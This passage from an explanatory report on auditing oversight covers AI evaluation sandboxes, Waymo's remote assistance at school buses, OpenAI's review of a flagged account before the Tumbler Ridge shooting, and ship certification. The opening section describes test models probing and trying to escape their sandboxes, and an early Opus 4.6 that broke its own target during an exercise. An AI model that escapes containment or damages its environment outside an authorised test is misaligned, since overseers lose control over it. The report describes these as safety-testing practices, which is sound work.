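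- **Exceptions:** If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go beyond the declared scope.
- **A trial of the sandbox:** The model under test first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and tries to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access. Its instructions are to stop and report if it succeeds.
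- **Solvable tasks:** Testers confirm that each challenge has a solution.
- **Explicit scope:** Every prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. It phrases limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment.
- **Live monitoring:** A monitor that has been given the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

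The rule about phrasing addresses a fault in the earlier tests. If a model is told there is no internet and then finds one, it has a reason to conclude that the internet is fake. An instruction to stay off the internet still applies if the connection is open.

Two of the impossible tasks could have passed a solvability check at the start because they became impossible during the run. The research model's target shut down after 24 hours, midway through the run, and the early Opus 4.6 broke its own target. An auditor should also test that the command for giving up works. The research model readily used such a command in reruns, and Opus 4.6 stayed in its exercise because its command failed.

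The practices leave most of the checking to the testers. In the tests Irregular built, the two companies didn't know they understood internet access differently, and the mistake went unnoticed from at least January until July. Written commitments from both sides might not have exposed it. Someone from Anthropic could have watched Irregular try to connect to an outside address from inside the environment before the first run.

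## Remote staff who advise driverless cars: Waymo in Austin

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote operator in another state gave the wrong answer to a question from the car. Waymo is a sister company of Google. Its driving software steers and brakes by itself, but when a scene is ambiguous, it can send a question to remote assistance, a team of operators who look at the car's camera images and send back information or advice.

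The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a westbound bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car, empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went by before an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

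### The software fault of autumn 2025

Waymo's cars had already been passing stopped school buses in Austin for a different reason. Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases since the start of the school year (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its driving software and explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software is designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. An August 20 release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in the way and drove off before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. The first known case was on September 22. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between November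 5 and 17. It linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

The two faults had the same outcome, but different checks would have found them:

| | Autumn 2025 | January 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the car moved off | The software calculated that it was blocking a priority vehicle | An operator answered "No" and the software accepted it |
| Could tests of the driving software alone have shown the problem? | Yes, with simulated school-bus stops | Only in part: they could show that the software accepts a wrong answer, but not that an operator would give one |
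| Useful check of the surroundings | Comparing citations with software release dates | Testing operators on school-bus scenes with known answers |

### What investigators have and have not concluded

The NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause and doesn't explain why the operator answered "No", what the operator could see, or how long the answer took. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest. The NTSB can only make recommendations.

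The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, is examining the software fix. In November 2026 it opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to the Reuters report *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined whether the later incidents happened because the fix was inadequate or for other reasons, such as wrong answers from operators.

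*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it. Koopman points out that most of the reports come from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who looked into the Austin cases, told KQED that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them.

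When the NTSB published its account of the January case, Waymo said it appreciated the board's work. The company had explained its remote assistance more fully two weeks earlier, in a letter from its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, to Senator Edward Markey. McNamara wrote that operators never drive the cars. He said that they answer questions, that the software decides whether to use the answers, and that the cars usually resolve the questions themselves before an answer arrives. Markey had also asked about any incidents in which remote advice played a part, but Waymo declined to answer, calling the information confidential.

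### The question and the picture on the console

An auditor of a remote-assistance centre could begin with the wording of the questions. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. A clearer version would ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. It would also let an unsure operator answer "can't tell", which would keep the car where it is. A wrong "No" is much worse than a wrong "Yes" because it may send the taxi toward a child rather than delay it.

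NHTSA had already asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance at school buses, the criteria for letting a car proceed, and how Waymo designs and changes the operators' interface. These questions were in its letter of December 3, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which also requested video of any remote assistance during an incident. The letter defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", so the investigation covered the operators' console 40 days before the wrong answer.

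Next, the auditor would look at what the operator sees. *Fleet response* (2024) describes live pictures from the car's outside cameras, a 3D view of what the software has detected, and a rewind function. An auditor should replay the exact pictures from January 12 on the same kind of screen. The car was heading east less than half an hour after sunrise on a clear day, so glare is one possibility to check, although the NTSB has not mentioned it. The access logs may also show whether the operator rewound the video. Waymo measures its operators on correctness and handling time, and pressure to respond quickly could discourage them from looking again.

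Delay is a less likely explanation. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The bus had its stop arms out long enough for several cars to pass, so a picture a fraction of a second old should still have shown the arms. But the median doesn't show how long the worst delays were, so the auditor should get the delay for this exchange from the logs.

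### Whether the car can overrule an answer

Waymo says in its letter that its software can reject suggestions, and that the company checks this in every release. It gives the example of a car that delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The car can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect, but an answer about flashing lights is harder to check because the car requests one when its own reading of the scene is uncertain.

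It could still weigh the answer against that reading. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%. Operators wrongly answer "No" to 1% of active signals and correctly answer "No" to 99% of inactive ones. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

or about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a reliable operator's answer may not justify moving. The car could wait, or send the question to a second operator. The second answer would add less protection if both operators misread the same ambiguous question, just as two monitors can miss the same attack.

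A certifier can test this part without any operators by feeding the software wrong answers in simulated school-bus stops and counting how often the car moves. Waymo may have improved this since January, but the test would be worth repeating for every release, because the August 2025 update accidentally changed how the cars behaved at school buses.

### Too many questions at once

Waymo treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. *Advice, not control* (2026), a post on its website, nevertheless says that about 70 operators are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The ratio alone doesn't show whether that is enough. If λ is the number of questions per minute, s the minutes an operator spends on each, and c the number of operators on duty, then the share of their time that is occupied is

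ρ = λs / c

Suppose 70 operators each take half a minute per question, so together they can answer 140 a minute. At 100 questions a minute, ρ is about 0.71 and waits are short. If a power cut raises the rate to 180, ρ is about 1.29 and the queue grows by 40 questions every minute. After half an hour, 1,200 questions are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait nearly nine minutes.

A similar problem occurred in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected almost a third of the city. Waymo (2026) described the event to California's utilities regulator. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an operator a request to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the reply. The first lights failed at about noon and caused little trouble. At around 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some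 cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion. It knew of two cars that emergency crews had to move by hand.

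Waiting for an answer is usually the cautious choice for a single car, but hundreds of waiting cars can block a city's streets. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask fewer questions. An auditor could test both by replaying the December questions at double the rate. The test should use the real duty roster, because Waymo's operators can answer only the types of question they are certified for. A centre with 70 people on duty may have far fewer who can help with a particular surge.

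Even a quick answer may not be enough, because Waymo's staff cannot drive the cars remotely. In another incident in Austin, a police officer had to climb into a Waymo and, with the company's help, took nearly a minute to disengage the driving system and drive the car into a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). An audit should therefore include the staff who talk to emergency crews.

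### Watching for hours or answering in seconds

Waymo's design avoids automation complacency, a well-known problem in which people supervising an automated system pay less attention when it rarely fails. The best-known road case is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. An Uber test car, driving itself at night, hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

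The NTSB reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor oversight of operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one the autumn before the crash. It could review video of its operators but rarely did.

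Waymo's software determines when to send an operator a question, and the exchange usually lasts seconds, so the operator doesn't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. But the operator hasn't seen the previous minute of the drive and has to understand an unfamiliar street quickly. Operators may also start to answer by habit if most questions of one type have the same answer, as users of coding agents do with approval prompts. Nobody has shown that this happened in Novi. An auditor could check whether accuracy falls late in a shift or after a long run of identical answers.

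Waymo's arrangement also depends on the software detecting when it needs help. In the autumn 2025 cases, the software wrongly moved the cars, and an operator who only responds to requests from the software cannot stop a car when it hasn't sent one.

### Waymo had already passed an audit

In November 2025, about two months before the wrong answer, Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote-assistance programme. The auditors examined training and working practices and spent several days at a site. They confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed an industry guide, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023).

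Errors can happen even when staff follow good procedures, as with Anthropic's caching fault, so the wrong answer doesn't prove that the audit was mistaken. But Waymo's announcement gives no error rate, so readers can't tell whether operators get one school-bus question in a hundred wrong or one in a million. In August 2026 the industry published a separate guide, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which gives auditors another set of recommendations to check.

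McNamara's letter describes extensive training at Waymo, including lectures, simulations with recorded events, and a certification test for each type of question. Operators recertify every six months, and team leads review samples of their work each month. An auditor could hide recorded school-bus scenes in the live queue, like the planted commands in Anthropic's coding study, and count the wrong answers. The answers would not affect cars on the road. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, operators would have to answer about 3,000 test questions without a mistake. The test should include difficult scenes, such as a bus in low sun or half hidden by a truck.

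The auditor should also ask what happens after a mistake. Waymo immediately decertifies the operator and requires retraining. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, investigates how the error occurred and may change its tools or procedures (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo may do this too, but if it only retrains the operator, an ambiguous console question that caused the mistake will remain for the next operator. Operators who fear losing their certification could also be less willing to report their mistakes.

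### Laws on remote operators

Regulators usually distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines assistance as information or advice, excluding the driving task and any immediate safety-critical intervention. The Austin case doesn't fit this definition neatly, because the operator only supplied information, but the car moved off as a result. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that a company can deny that its staff drive the cars remotely without denying that they perform some of the driving task. If they do, that raises questions about licences and accountability.

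Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government license companies to run journeys with nobody on board responsible for the driving. Licence holders will have to detect and deal with problems during a journey, and regulations will set out the details. In June 2025, the government announced plans for passenger pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027.

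Germany's rules have been in force longer and are more specific. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the driving system from outside the vehicle. A 2022 regulation sets qualifications for the job, including technical training. A separate trial regulation, which took effect in December 2025, covers remote driving.

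The German Act also requires the car to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. This would have been only a partial safeguard in Austin, because the software might have judged the manoeuvre harmless when no child was in the car's path, even though one could have stepped out a second later. The Act separately requires the car to obey traffic law by itself, and that requirement applies more directly to a school bus.

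California requires companies that test cars without drivers to train their remote operators and ensure they hold the right class of licence. In April 2025, the state's motor vehicle department proposed a broader revision of its rules, with separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. It also requires the cars to have a voice link between emergency crews and a remote human operator. The utilities regulator is reviewing its own rules for driverless taxis. Waymo told it that the San Francisco power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the review should address.

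Some standards cover the equipment rather than the staff. ISO 7856 (ISO, 2025) covers remote support for low-speed automated vehicles and includes test procedures and requirements for fields of view, delay and record-keeping. A certifier could adapt these for faster cars. Ship classification societies already have rules for remote control rooms.

### The 2026 Senate findings

None of those state or foreign rules applied in Austin, and the United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). News reports called this a Senate report, but it came from one senator's office and not from a committee. Markey's staff questioned seven companies and reported five main findings:

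- All seven refused to disclose how often their operators help the cars.
- Only Waymo uses operators overseas. About half of its operators are in the Philippines.
- Only Waymo has a substantial share of operators without an American driving licence. Those in the Philippines hold a local one.
- Delays vary widely. Average one-way figures run from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and each company appears to set its own limit.
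- Every company said that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin case casts doubt on this.

The first and last findings are the most useful to a certifier. Without the number of questions, an outsider cannot turn a count of wrong answers into an error rate or work out how large a surge a centre could handle. Waymo objects that the raw number is a poor measure of its software because many questions resolve themselves. It could address this by publishing how many answers its cars used and what share of those were wrong.

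The findings on location and licences raise reasonable concerns, but they don't explain the January case. Two open questions in the report are whether the operator held an American licence and whether the operator received an outdated picture. The operator was in Novi, Michigan, so a Philippine licence is unlikely, and the delay from Waymo's American centres is normally short. The report's evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous also comes from research on remote driving, where a person has to steer in real time. Markey has urged NHTSA to investigate and is working on a bill to regulate remote operators, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. If the bill only required operators to work in the United States and hold an American licence, the operator in the January case would probably already have complied.

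## Staff who review flagged conversations: OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge

Reviewers at OpenAI may have to judge whether a stranger who writes about violence is dangerous enough to report to the police. They can take longer than a Waymo operator, who has seconds to answer a narrow question about a street. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after such a review but did not report the user. On February 10, 2026, that user killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. About 25 others were injured, and the attacker also died, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

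### The decision not to call the police

Sixteen days after the attack, OpenAI explained its handling of the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account, which then went to human review. Reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI concluded that the user had broken its rules, so it closed the account. It did not refer the account to the police because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

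Accounts of the internal debate come from the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed the account. Some saw a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention a disagreement.

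Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district have since sued OpenAI. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities (McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). No court has tested that claim yet.

The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users missed. O'Leary says the company found the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then passed it to the police.

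### Which part failed

The monitor flagged the first account eight months before the attack. After that, the outcome depended on a written threshold, a review process and the managers who had authority to decide. These are all separate from the model's weights, as is the system that missed the second account. No test of the model could have shown how managers would respond when their staff recommended calling the police.

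The lawsuits also concern the model itself. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California described ChatGPT's responses to the user as "a central issue in these cases", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Developers can test a model's responses before release, for example with long simulated conversations in which a user gradually shows warning signs. Good results would not show whether anyone at the company would report such a user.

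OpenAI has worded its threshold for referral in several ways. An earlier announcement, quoted by Futurism, said the company "may" refer cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". After the attack, a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk" of such harm, while O'Leary's letter mentioned credible and imminent "planning". Planning is a narrower requirement than risk, since someone can be dangerous without having written down a plan. Two conscientious reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same account if one used the first wording and the other used the last. An auditor would need the internal text in force in June 2025.

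### Changes at OpenAI

OpenAI has announced these changes to its review process and to ChatGPT:

- Its referral criteria now allow for a user who poses an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, O'Leary writes, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.
- In February 2026 it promised a direct point of contact with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.
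- In April it described a further stage of review for the most serious cases, in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also says that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The word "may" has gone, and so has "serious physical".
- In October it announced that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. It also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes.

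O'Leary dates the work on the referral criteria to "several months" before her letter, so some of the new criteria may have been in force before the attack. She does not mention in the letter that OpenAI re-examined accounts it had banned under the old criteria, though doing so would have taken little work. When a company lowers its reporting threshold, it can review the cases it narrowly decided not to report, and an auditor should ask whether it did.

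### What courts and regulators have decided so far

By early December 2026, no court or regulator had ruled on whether OpenAI should have told the police. In the December 3 order, the judge refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs sealed and ordered their release on December 8, with limited redactions and without the conversations about weapons and explosives.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. McIntyre reports that the company argues the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff relies on a California case that obliges psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The comparison is also imperfect because a therapist has met the patient, while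 OpenAI's reviewers have only a transcript. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce documents in September. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The commissioner is looking at how the chatbot used personal information and whether its responses could influence behaviour, so the investigation may not address OpenAI's decision about whether to alert police.

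### What a lower threshold would cost

After a disaster, the obvious remedy is to report more people. The difficulty is that very few of the people who write something alarming go on to attack anyone. In an invented example, a company's monitors send 100,000 accounts a year to its reviewers because of violent content, and ten of those users will later carry out an attack. The company is choosing between two thresholds:

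| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Other users reported | 100 (0.1%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| Share of reports that concern a future attacker | 3.8% | 0.4% |

If π is the share of flagged users who will attack, s the share of those whom the company reports, and f the share of everyone else it reports, then the last row is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

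Because π is 0.0001, even a small f produces far more false reports than true ones. Using the lower threshold means reporting four more attackers and 1,900 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 475 such people for each additional attacker. If the police can prevent half of the attacks they hear about, 950 such people are reported for each additional attack prevented.

Whether that is too many depends on what happens after a report. A phone call or a visit from a social worker would be justified to prevent a mass killing, but armed officers at the wrong door could get someone killed. Futurism asked how OpenAI works out where a user is, and how it guards against people who write threats while impersonating someone else to get police sent to that person's home. Some of the 1,900 reports would still be useful because they would concern people in crisis who need help.

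The two columns also assume that the reviewers stay equally accurate. With better information, reviewers could catch more attackers without reporting so many other people. The police may already have some of that information. The Decoder mentions that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had also left warning signs on Roblox, a gaming platform. Reviewers at OpenAI would not normally see those signs.

Outsiders can't tell which column OpenAI resembles. The company says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that it gave no baseline. Without earlier figures, readers can't tell whether 200 is an increase. To judge the threshold, they would also need to know how many accounts reviewers considered and what the police found when they followed up.

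### The privacy objection

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes lowering the threshold. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he argues that a duty to report would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could expose innocent people to police investigations. He also doubts that the duty would apply only to chatbots. Technology companies also carry text messages, emails and stored documents, so the same rule would presumably cover almost everything people write. Geist accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban in this case, but he would judge the company by its processes and whether it followed them.

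British Columbia's government replies that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the deaths (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). That is possible but not certain, because nobody knows what officers would have done with a report eight months before the attack. Reporting this user would have required no further surveillance by OpenAI, since its monitors had already found the conversations and its staff had already read them.

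Geist's objection is stronger against a general legal duty to report than against reporting in this one case. A company that could be sued for every attacker it missed, but not for the harmless people it reported, would have good reason to scan more conversations and report almost everything.

Geist wants companies to publish the standards they use and yearly totals of their reports to the authorities. This seems practical, since OpenAI already publishes a yearly report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives half-yearly counts of government requests and of its 126,597 reports about child exploitation. OpenAI has also promised a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). But published totals would not let outsiders examine a disputed decision. British Columbia's attorney general said in September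 that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). An auditor with access to individual cases could help examine such decisions.

### What an auditor could measure in a review team

Caseload is the simplest measure. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must read. Suppose 2,000 flagged accounts arrive each day, and 20 reviewers each have six hours for reading. That leaves 3.6 minutes per account, which is very little for conversations that may span several days. Reviewers who read such material for hours may also lose concentration, as console operators do.

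The auditor should measure the time from the first flag to a decision, and look at the slowest cases as well as the median. Checking whether violence is imminent makes little sense if the account has already waited in a queue for a week.

To find out whether reviewers apply the threshold consistently, the auditor can give two of them the same accounts. The raw rate of agreement is misleading when reports are rare. Suppose each reviewer recommends reporting 20 accounts out of 1,000, but only 8 accounts appear on both lists. They still agree on 976 accounts, or 97.6%, mainly because they both dismiss nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

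κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Two people who each picked 20 accounts at random would agree about 96.1% of the time, so κ is about 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 20 accounts that the first reviewer would report, 12 go unreported if they happen to reach the second reviewer instead, which is a fault whatever the right threshold for reporting is.

The records should also show who made each decision. An auditor could count how often managers overrule a recommendation to call the police and how often they overrule a recommendation not to, and check whether they write down their reasons. If the plaintiffs are right about June 2025, that case would be in the first count. A company could also let any reviewer send a disputed case to someone outside the management chain, and the auditor could check whether anyone uses that option.

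Auditors should test whether the company recognises banned users who return. With the company's permission, testers could open accounts, get themselves banned and try to return, first with only a new email address and then with a new phone and payment card as well. They would record how many returning testers the company recognises and how long it takes. This matters because a ban by itself does not make a dangerous person less dangerous, and the company can no longer monitor that person unless it recognises their next account.

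Appeals provide some evidence of how often OpenAI wrongly acts against users. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says that the company reverses a ban if the user's appeal succeeds, so an auditor could track how often that happens. A user whom OpenAI reports to the police may never learn of the report and so have no chance to appeal. To check those reports, the auditor would have to ask the police what came of them.

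Much of this work exposes private conversations to more strangers, which is part of Geist's objection. The auditor could run the tests of agreement and speed on invented conversations, and limit real ones to a small sample with names removed.

### Why an audit can't set the threshold

If OpenAI's rule in June 2025 did require evidence of imminent planning, and the account contained none, an auditor would have correctly recorded that the staff followed the rule, and the police would still not have known about the account.

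More data would not fully solve this. A company may see one attack in a year or none, so an auditor can't reliably measure what share of future attackers a threshold would miss. Testers can measure an automated monitor's error rate because they can plant thousands of examples. Even if the figures in the invented example were exact, someone would still have to decide whether finding one more attacker justifies reporting 475 harmless people. Auditors have no special competence to decide that, and the company isn't neutral either, because it risks both lawsuits over missed attackers and the loss of users who value privacy.

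An audit could help legislators choose a threshold for contacting the police. The auditor could apply several possible thresholds to a year of past cases and publish how many people the company would have reported under each. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. Under such rules, auditors could hold every company's reviewers to the same standard.

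## How ship classification societies certify hulls, companies and control rooms

Merchant shipping has separate certificates for the ship, the company that runs it and the people who sail it. Since July 2026 it has also had voluntary certificates for control rooms on shore. Classification societies do much of the checking. These private bodies set technical rules for ships, inspect ships against them and issue certificates.

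Ship classification grew out of a committee that insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed in 1760 to assess the ships they were asked to insure. The committee graded hulls with letters and, later, equipment with numbers, which is the origin of the expression "A1", according to *Classification societies* (2022), an introduction by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). Most of these grades are no longer used, and a ship is now either in class or out of it. More than 50 organisations offer some form of classification, but IACS estimates that its members class over 90% of the commercial tonnage in international trade.

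### From the drawings to the five-year survey

Each society publishes its own rules, which cover the strength of the hull and the reliability of the propulsion, steering and power systems. IACS members agree on minimum requirements, and any member may set stricter ones.

When a company orders a new ship, the society first reviews the design plans against its rules. Its inspectors, or surveyors, then visit the makers of key parts such as the steel and the engine, attend the construction in the shipyard and join the sea trials. If the ship conforms, the society issues a certificate of class. The certificate runs for five years, provided the ship passes these surveys along the way:

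| Survey | Timing | What the surveyor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Within three months of the certificate's anniversary | General condition of the hull, equipment and machinery, with some tests |
| Intermediate | About halfway through the five years | The structure in more detail, with stricter criteria for older ships |
| Bottom | Twice in five years, at most 36 months apart | The outside of the hull, in dry dock or afloat |
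| Renewal | Every five years | Structure, machinery and essential systems in depth, often with ultrasonic measurements of the steel |

An annual survey may take a few hours, while a renewal survey can take weeks. Even then, surveyors examine only selected parts in detail. If they find corrosion or damage that affects the ship's class, the society can set a condition of class, which obliges the owner to make a specific repair by a deadline. An AI auditor could set similar conditions. For example, the online shop whose agent could split a $340 refund into four $85 payments might keep its certificate on condition that it fixed the flaw within two weeks.

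If an owner misses the deadline for an annual, intermediate or renewal survey, the society normally suspends the ship's class automatically until a surveyor has done the survey. It can also suspend class if the owner makes alterations that affect class and doesn't call a surveyor. After six months of suspension, the society withdraws class. It publishes these decisions and informs the flag state, the country where the ship is registered.

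This timetable suits steel, which usually corrodes slowly. If a certificate's anniversary is April 15, the annual survey can take place any time from January 16 to July 15, so consecutive surveys may be 18 months apart. By contrast, the length limit that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 lasted four days.

IACS says the certificate confirms that the ship complies with the society's rules but is not "a warranty of safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness". The society has no control over how people crew, operate and maintain the ship between surveys, and classification generally does not cover the number or qualifications of the crew.

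Governments nevertheless rely on the societies. Governments have agreed on safety and pollution requirements through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, and each flag state must enforce them on its own ships. Many flag states lack the staff or expertise to inspect ships around the world, so they delegate the work to the societies. IACS's *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* (2022) describes how a society issues "statutory" certificates on the state's behalf, in addition to its own certificate of class. If a ship loses its class, the flag state generally invalidates the statutory certificates for its construction and equipment too.

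### The ferry that sailed with its doors open

On March 6, 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crew member whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were closed. Captains had earlier asked the company for warning lights on the bridge, but managers dismissed the idea.

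A surveyor could have watched those doors open and close properly without learning that nobody reliably checked them before departure. According to *A validation study of ISM Code's continual effectiveness* (Mok, D'agostini and Ryoo, 2023), the IMO began to focus on how companies manage their ships after the disaster. The IMO adopted the International Safety Management Code (ISM Code) in 1993 and made it mandatory from July 1, 1998.

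The Code requires each shipping company to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for running its ships, handling emergencies, reporting accidents and auditing itself. The company must also name a person on shore with direct access to its top managers. If a middle manager ignores a captain's request for warning lights, the captain can ask this person to raise it with them.

A Document of Compliance covers the company, and a Safety Management Certificate covers each ship. Both last five years, during which auditors examine the company every year and each ship twice, according to *International Safety Management Code failures*, an opinion column in Baird Maritime. Because they check both the company and its ships, auditors can catch a crew that ignores a good manual or a head office that ignores a good crew. If a company loses its Document of Compliance, its ships lose their certificates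 too.

AI companies could have a similar pair of certificates, one for the company's procedures and one for each product. At xAI, the first would have covered the controls on who could edit Grok's prompt, and the second would have covered the prompt that was live.

Ships' officers also need individual certificates of competence under STCW, an international convention of 1978, and must renew them every five years. The company proposes a minimum crew for each ship, and the flag state approves it. By contrast, staff who review flagged conversations at AI companies need no public licence, and no outside body approves how many there should be.

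The ISM Code sets goals and lets each company write its own procedures for meeting them. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), by a panel of four maritime experts, explains that this is because companies seem best placed to identify their own operational risks. But this freedom can produce a lot of paperwork. Mok and colleagues cite a survey of seafarers from 102 Korean shipping companies in which 97% reported more work because of the safety management system and only 24% had considerable knowledge of the Code.

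### Did the Code make ships safer?

The world fleet lost about 200 ships a year three decades ago and 26 in 2023, a fall of 87%. But governments also tightened the rules on crew training and ship design during that period, and navigation equipment improved. The IMO panel notes that most studies have been inconclusive about the Code's contribution.

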